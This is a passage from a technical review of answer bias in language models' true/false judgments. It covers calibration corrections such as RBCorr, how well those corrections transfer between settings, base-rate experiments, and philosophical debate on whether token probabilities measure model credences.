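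Their alternative, leave-one-out calibration, removes each labeled example from the prompt in turn and has the model classify it using the others. It averages the resulting probabilities within each label before combining them, so an unbalanced choice of examples distorts the estimate less. With 8 or 16 examples, this method had higher F1 and less bias than contextual and domain-context calibration, but considerable RSD remained.

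### How much did the corrections help?

*RBCorr* tested 12 open-weight models from the Falcon3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families on about 6,600 yes/no questions from four balanced sets. Half were base models and half were instruction-tuned. The paper compared three corrections on the two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, with an instruction and two worked examples in the prompt. The last three columns show the change in accuracy in percentage points.

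| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy before | Contextual | Batch | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Base | 74.2% | +11.8 | +12.1 | +12.4 |
| Arithmetic | Instruct | 78.8% | +3.2 | +5.2 | +5.8 |
| bAbI (reading comprehension) | Base | 59.0% | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| bAbI (reading comprehension) | Instruct | 86.6% | +2.8 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| COMPS (general knowledge) | Base | 79.0% | +6.9 | +8.5 | +8.0 |
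| COMPS (general knowledge) | Instruct | 86.3% | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| EWoK (short contexts) | Base | 65.9% | +6.6 | +6.0 | +6.6 |
| EWoK (short contexts) | Instruct | 75.0% | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.5 |

The 28.9-point gain on bAbI is less surprising given the base model's TVD of 0.410 before correction, which means it gave one of the two answers 91% of the time. On a balanced set, such a model can score at most 59%, and only if all of its rarer answers are correct. It scored 59.0%. The model evidently gave its less favoured answer only when the evidence for it was very strong, so moving the threshold recovered much of the lost accuracy. RBCorr raised the score to 87.9%, close to the corrected instruction-tuned model's 88.7%.

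The instruction-tuned model had less bias to remove and gained much less from correction. On general knowledge, its TVD was only 0.036, and no correction improved its accuracy. These results suggest modest gains for current chat models, though no model tested had more than 70 billion parameters.

Batch calibration and RBCorr estimate nearly the same quantity when the test set is balanced, so their gains were usually similar. On bAbI, RBCorr left less bias, with a TVD of 0.009 compared with 0.103 for batch calibration. One reason may be that batch calibration refined its first-batch estimate as more questions arrived, so it corrected the early ones less accurately.

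Contextual calibration performed worst on four-choice MMLU questions. It lowered the base model's accuracy by 9.5 to 14.0 points, depending on the subject area, and made its answers much more lopsided. The instruction-tuned model lost at most 1.7 points. Batch calibration and RBCorr changed accuracy by no more than 0.7 points in either model. If "N/A" replaces the options as well as the question, a model may default to a letter that it doesn't favour when the prompt contains real options. The contextual estimate would then correct a bias that is largely absent from the test.

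### Does one estimate work elsewhere?

*RBCorr* tested whether a model's label prior can be measured once and reused. It applied a correction estimated in one setting to another that differed only in the question set, the model or the prompt. New models came from the same family, and new question sets had the same number of options. A transfer counted as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the bias reduction and the accuracy gain from a correction estimated in the target setting. Each estimate used 500 questions.

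| What changed | Successful transfers | Average change in accuracy, all transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | 200 of 912 (21.9%) | +1.3 points |
| Model | 105 of 1,008 (10.4%) | −0.1 points |
| Prompt format | 65 of 624 (10.4%) | 0.0 points |

The 80% rule is strict, since a correction that kept only half of a large gain would still be useful. But the averages don't depend on that rule, and they show almost no benefit from a correction estimated for another model or prompt. Bias rose slightly, by an average TVD of 0.03 when the correction came from another model and 0.01 when it came from another prompt. An evaluator therefore has to estimate b̂ again for each model, prompt and kind of question.

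The failures between question sets also raise doubts about using one constant within a mixed test. If the lean is −2 nats for negated statements and 0 for simple ones, an equal mixture gives a b̂ of −1. After correction, answers to the negated statements still lean toward "No" by 1 nat, and answers to the simple ones now lean toward "Yes" by 1 nat. These errors can offset each other, so the total number of "Yes" answers may look balanced.

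Estimating b̂ separately for each kind of statement would fix this example, but the labels must be balanced within each kind. Otherwise, when one kind is true more often than another, the correction removes that evidence. If the model ranks statements within a kind wrongly, as Laubrock's base models did with negation, subtracting a constant can't correct their order.

### Is a corrected probability better calibrated?

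Zhao and colleagues compare their method to zeroing a scale before use and say that its aim differs from that of statistical calibration. *TriCalRAG* (2026), which applies contextual and batch calibration to the diagnosis of computer faults, states that its measure of imbalance, the share of positive predictions, does not measure probabilistic calibration. Accuracy and TVD depend only on which side of the threshold each score falls, so neither shows whether 90% of statements with a corrected score of 0.90 are true.

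A correction can raise accuracy while worsening calibration. Suppose half the statements in a set have an evidence term of +3, and 65% of these are true. The other half have an evidence term of −3, and 35% of these are true. The label prior is −3.2. The Brier score in the table is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better.

| | Before correction | After subtracting −3.2 |
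|---|---|---|
| Probability, statements that are 65% true | 0.450 | 0.953 |
| Probability, statements that are 35% true | 0.002 | 0.047 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 65% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Brier score | 0.308 | 0.319 |

The correction removes the prior exactly, but both calibration measures get worse because the evidence was far too strong for how often the statements were true, and the lean toward "No" had kept half of the probabilities near 0.5. Dividing the corrected log-odds by a temperature of 4.85 would give the correct probabilities, 0.65 and 0.35.

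The formula for a correction can distort the probabilities. Zhao and colleagues write the general form of theirs as a softmax of the adjusted probabilities, because the GPT-3 interface didn't give them logits. With the film-review prompt, subtracting 0.48 nats should lower a score of 0.99 for "Positive" to 0.98, but dividing by the "N/A" probabilities and then applying the softmax lowers it to 0.83. Both methods choose the same label, so accuracy is the same, but anyone using the result as a confidence score should renormalize the divided probabilities instead of applying the softmax.

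*Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) encountered the same limit with image classifiers. Its researchers rescaled the log-probabilities as well as shifting them, because the original probabilities were miscalibrated even when the proportions of the classes had not changed. For two labels, the equivalent correction is

L′(s) = (L(s) − b̂) / T.

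An evaluator can choose b̂ and T together by minimising the Brier score or a similar loss on labeled statements, and should then measure calibration on separate statements. The proportion of true statements in the labeled set should match the proportion expected in use. If 90% of the statements in an application are true, fitting on a balanced set would make the probabilities too low, even if the fit recovered the label prior exactly.

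## Can a lean toward "False" be a reasonable expectation?

Subtracting the label prior makes sense if the prior is a mistake. But if most statements people ask about are false, a respondent who knows this should lean toward "False" before considering any particular one. A language model may have learned this expectation from text.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the lean. If π is the share of true statements among those that people ask about, then

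log-odds that s is true = ln(π / (1 − π)) + evidence about s.

With π = 0.2, the first term is ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39. A respondent whose evidence for a statement is +2 nats should reach log-odds of 0.61, a probability of 0.65. A second respondent with the same evidence expects half of the statements to be true but prefers the token "False" by 1.39 nats, and also reaches 0.61. The two give identical answers to every statement, so they have the same accuracy, d' and c. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because the two explanations predict the same data and more answers to the same prompt can't show which one is correct.

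Subtracting the mean over a balanced set, as RBCorr does, removes the 1.39 nats in both cases and gives a probability of 0.88. This recovers the second respondent's actual opinion. For the first respondent, 0.88 is how likely the statement would be if half of such statements were true. If only 20% of them are true, the original 0.65 was right and the corrected score is too high.

### Is the whole constant bias?

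The argument for removing all of it has three premises:

1. The label prior is the same for every statement.
2. Something that is the same for every statement carries no information about which statements are true.
3. A truth judgment should depend only on information about which statements are true.

If all three hold, the label prior should not affect the judgment. The first is at best approximately correct, since RBCorr's estimates rarely transferred between question sets. The second is correct, because adding a constant doesn't change the ranking. The argument fails at the third, because a probability also depends on how many statements are true. A doctor who ignores how rare a disease is will diagnose it too often, even though its rarity is the same for every patient.

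A lean toward "False" lowers accuracy on the test set, which is balanced. The lean could still be reasonable given the information the model had, since nobody told it that the set was balanced.

It is less clear whether models have learned to expect false statements. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that in a collection of news articles, annotators marked as false only 2.1% of the events they were certain about. A model that expected the same share in a truth-judgment prompt would lean toward "True" by 3.8 nats. Statements followed by "Is this true?" are probably false more often, because people seldom ask about things nobody doubts, but the news figures don't show how much more often.

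The same data suggest that a good text predictor should adjust its expectation to the context. Two events from one article were both false about twice as often as they would be if false events were spread at random, so once one event is known to be false, the chance that another in the article is false rises from 2.1% to about 4.3%, an increase of 0.75 nats. The annotators judged whether events had happened, which is only roughly the same as judging whether statements are true.

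Some of the leans in earlier sections are hard to defend as expectations. Claude Sonnet 4.5's pull toward "no" almost disappeared when the model answered with letters, but an expectation about the right answer should have remained when the labels changed. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus called nearly every negated statement false, including "The city of Bokaro is not in China". A city lies outside almost every country, so a statement of this form with a randomly chosen country is nearly always true, and a sensible expectation would have leaned toward "True".

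### Which tests can separate an expectation from a preference?

If a model leans toward "False" when asked "Is this true?", the lean could come from a preference for the word "No", a preference for rejecting whatever the question proposes (a verdict pull), or an expectation that most statements are false. The table shows how the lean should change with the prompt under each explanation.

| Change to the prompt | Preference for "No" | Preference for rejecting | Expectation of false statements |
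|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the meanings of the labels | Reverses | Stays | Stays |
| Ask "Is this false?" | Reverses | Reverses | Stays |
| State that half are true | Stays | Stays | Disappears |
| Show mostly true examples | May weaken | May weaken | Weakens |

If the model follows the instructions, averaging over swapped labels and reversed questions therefore removes both preferences but leaves the expectation. On a balanced set, the remaining lean may also have other causes, such as stronger evidence against the false statements than for the true ones.

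Checking whether a model's probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1 is a limited test of coherence, because the choice of statement can itself be evidence. Suppose people mostly ask about false statements, and a model gives both "Bokaro is in India" and "Bokaro is not in India" a probability of 0.2. Being asked about the first statement is evidence against Bokaro being in India, while being asked about the second is evidence for it. Both answers can therefore be reasonable even though they don't add up to 1.

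This defence works only if the person asking could have known which version was false. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, an example that *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses to show that coherence can be tested without knowing the truth. Someone who asks whether the number is even can't have picked "even" because it was false. If a model leans toward "False" for both "even" and "odd", such an expectation is a poor explanation. The model might still be using "False" to mean that nobody knows, so an evaluator should also read a few full replies.

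#### Stating the share of true statements

If the prompt gives the share of true statements as q, the model's log-odds should be

L(s) = evidence + preference + k × ln(q / (1 − q)).

An ideal observer has k = 1. An evaluator can estimate k by comparing stated shares of 20% and 80%, but this doesn't show what the original lean consisted of, because a model with a pure preference for "False" could still respond correctly to the stated share. A stated share of 50% is more informative, because the last term is then zero and any remaining constant has to come from something other than the expected share. This assumes that the model believes the stated share and replaces its earlier expectation with it.

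Worked examples indirectly convey the share of statements that are true. An observer that initially considers every share equally likely would expect 75% of statements to be true after seeing eight true ones in ten, which gives a prior of 1.10 nats. An observer with a firm earlier expectation would change its estimate less, so there is no single correct change. The examples also contain the word "True" eight times, and a model might repeat the more frequent word. Running the test once with A for "True" and once with B would distinguish copying, which follows the letter, from an expectation, which follows the meaning.

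Another approach avoids answer words entirely. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) uses pairs of openings such as "The following statement is factually true:" and "The following statement is factually false:". One can divide the probability of the statement's text after the first opening by its probability after the second. If the model's probabilities reflected the literal meaning of both openings, then by Bayes' rule the logarithm of this ratio would measure the evidence that the statement is true, without depending on the share of statements expected to be true. The statement's fluency would also largely cancel, because its wording is the same both times.

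### What happens when the prompt states a base rate?

Laubrock ran the base-rate test on a different kind of judgment. The models read German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries, and judged whether a human or an AI had written each text. The prompt stated that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study were AI-written. Going from 20% to 80% should shift an ideal observer's log-odds for "AI" by

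ln(0.8 / 0.2) − ln(0.2 / 0.8) = ln 16 = 2.77 nats

for every text. The table gives the average shifts in nats. Laubrock used two versions of the sentence, one naming the AI share first and one naming the human share first, but ran the second version on only three model families.

| Model | Base, AI share first | Post-trained, AI share first | Base, human share first | Post-trained, human share first |
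|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.18 | 10.65 | 0.16 | 5.61 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.50 | 10.93 | – | – |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.41 | 6.25 | – | – |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 | 5.39 | 1.35 | 4.37 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 1.17 | 1.21 | 1.07 | 1.48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.40 | 3.67 | – | – |

The base models shifted in the right direction, but by only 6% to 51% of the ideal amount. Their shifts were nearly the same for every text, as they should be for a change of prior. Laubrock points out that people also tend to adjust too little in such tasks.

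Five of the six post-trained models shifted too much when the stated share changed. For Gemma 3 12B, raising the share from 20% to 80% multiplied the odds of "AI" by about 56,000 instead of 16. The shifts also varied considerably between texts, so the stated share no longer had a constant effect. Naming the human share first cut the shift of the post-trained Gemma 3 4B by almost half, even though it gives the same information.

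Part of the overreaction occurs because post-trained models give more extreme log-odds in general. With the human share first, OLMo 2's shift rose from 1.35 to 4.37 nats after post-training, but it hardly changed relative to the spread of the model's log-odds between texts of the same class (2.5 standard deviations before and 2.4 after). A temperature adjustment could correct most of that increase, but it couldn't do so for Gemma 3 4B, whose relative shift rose from 0.8 to 4.2 standard deviations. Laubrock speculates that post-trained models treat the sentence less as prior information and more as a hint about which answer is expected.

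The stated share mainly affected the threshold, c. Raising the share moved c toward "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text whatever the share. The value of d' changed by an average of 0.14, in no consistent direction. Adding a sentence that put the share at 50% moved c by an average of 0.42. The sentence may have replaced an unstated expectation, but reversing the answer options moved c by more, so the wording itself is at least as likely to explain the shift.

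These results count against treating the constant as a fixed preference for a word, because a single sentence can change it by several nats. They also count against treating it as a well-behaved prior probability, because the shifts were the wrong size and depended on the order of the sentence.

These effect sizes may not carry over to truth judgments. Laubrock stated a base rate only for authorship, where the models' answers were often close to chance. A model with strong evidence about a fact might give less weight to a stated share of true statements. The experiment with worked examples doesn't help either, because its examples were always half human-written and half AI-written. A version for factual statements would need stated shares of 20%, 50% and 80%, answer letters assigned both ways, and questions asked in both directions.

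### Which probability could be a degree of belief?

In philosophy, a credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition. Suppose a model has 1.5 nats of evidence for a statement, a 20% prior that the statement is true, a 0.5-nat bias toward the word "False", and a label mass of 0.90. Its log-odds for "True" over "False" are 1.5 − 1.39 − 0.5 = −0.39.

| Version | Probability | Question it answers |
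|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.36 | How likely is the affirmative label to come next? |
| Renormalized | 0.40 | How likely is it, given that one of the two labels comes next? |
| Label-balanced | 0.53 | How likely is the statement, given the expected share? |
| Prior-corrected | 0.82 | How likely would it be if half of such statements were true? |

The same model thus looks mildly doubtful, undecided or fairly confident, depending on which version someone reports.

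The raw probability is the least plausible candidate for a credence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine "bridge principles", which are rules for deriving credences from token probabilities. They reject using the probability of "Yes" because it leaves out other affirmative words. They also reject using the sum over all affirmative words because it counts probability on irrelevant tokens, such as "triangle", as doubt.

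Renormalizing over affirmations and denials removes the irrelevant tokens, but Keeling and Street reject this too. They see no principled reason to leave out words such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the statement. There is no obvious way to include these words, either. If "Yes" has a probability of 70% and "probably" has 12%, one would have to combine the probability of writing each word with the degree of confidence it expresses.

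In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) defend the renormalized number. They define a model's credence in p as the probability of assenting to p divided by the probability of either assenting or dissenting, and they accept "Yes" and "No" alone as an approximation. They leave out hedges because "I am quite sure that p" combines assent to p with a comment on the speaker's own confidence. Including such comments in the definition would make it impossible to ask whether they match the model's credence. This is a good reason to exclude hedges, though the ratio is still not very informative when label mass is low.

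Under this definition, a preference for "No" lowers the credence itself. If a model has no evidence either way but prefers "No" by 0.9 nats, its credence is 0.29 in both p and not-p. Hofweber and colleagues would count this as a failure of rationality in the model, not a fault in the measurement. They cite an argument by the philosopher James Joyce that incoherent credences are needlessly inaccurate. In this case, the squared errors of the two credences add up to 0.59 whether p is true or false, while credences of 0.5 would give 0.50.

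It seems more natural to say that the model is undecided and that the word "No" distorts the reading. If the lean goes away when letters replace the words, it does so even though the model has the same information about p. Herrmann and Levinstein propose coherence as one standard for a belief-like state, which includes staying the same when someone rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning. A number that depends on whether "No" or "B" stands for "false" does badly on this standard.

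The label-balanced probability is therefore the best candidate of the four for measuring what the model believes, particularly if the evaluator also balances the direction of the question. It removes preferences for words and verdicts but keeps the expected share of true statements, which belongs in a belief about whether a statement is true. The prior-corrected probability removes that expectation too, so it measures the strength of the evidence rather than the model's overall belief.

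For practical decisions, the prior-corrected version can still be the better starting point. Someone who knows the share π of true statements in an application can add ln(π / (1 − π)) to the corrected log-odds. In the example, a share of 90% gives log-odds of 1.5 + 2.20 = 3.70 and a probability of 0.98, while a share of 20% gives the label-balanced 0.53 again. The model's own expectation then no longer affects the result. This works only if the evidence term has the right scale.

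#### Reasons to doubt that any of them is a credence

Averaging a model's answers over label assignments produces a number that doesn't depend on the labels, but the model still answers differently under each assignment. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs in language models from behaviour alone. To measure people's beliefs, researchers can offer bets or pay for forecasts using a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it.

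They propose looking for a representation of truth inside the network instead. It should be accurate, coherent and consistent across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output. This is difficult too. They report that the accuracy of one set of probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the data included negated statements, so those probes had detected something other than truth.

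Keeling and Street go further, arguing that the evidence that language models have credences is inconclusive. Probes show that a model's internal states contain information about truth, but this information may not take the form of beliefs, let alone beliefs that come in degrees. Even if models have credences, the usual methods may not measure them. Asking "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can produce different probabilities, and there is no reason to treat either question as the right one. Averaging over many phrasings would reduce the effect of any single wording, but we would still need a reason to think that the average tracks a belief.

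A base model's lean toward "False" might be an accurate record of how often "False" follows such questions in text, without being an expectation about the world. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas a base model's internal states are defective only if they predict text badly. On this view, a base model generally has no beliefs, though a model fine-tuned for truthfulness may have them. Herrmann and Levinstein reply to similar arguments that a training goal doesn't settle how a system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in many areas because doing so helped them reproduce.

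An evaluator can use the scores without settling this dispute. Keeling and Street acknowledge that for engineering purposes such as limiting misinformation, the probabilities only need to be calibrated, whether or not they reflect credences. The source of a lean toward "False" still matters, because a prior expectation that 20% of statements are true improves calibration when about 20% are true and harms it when most are.
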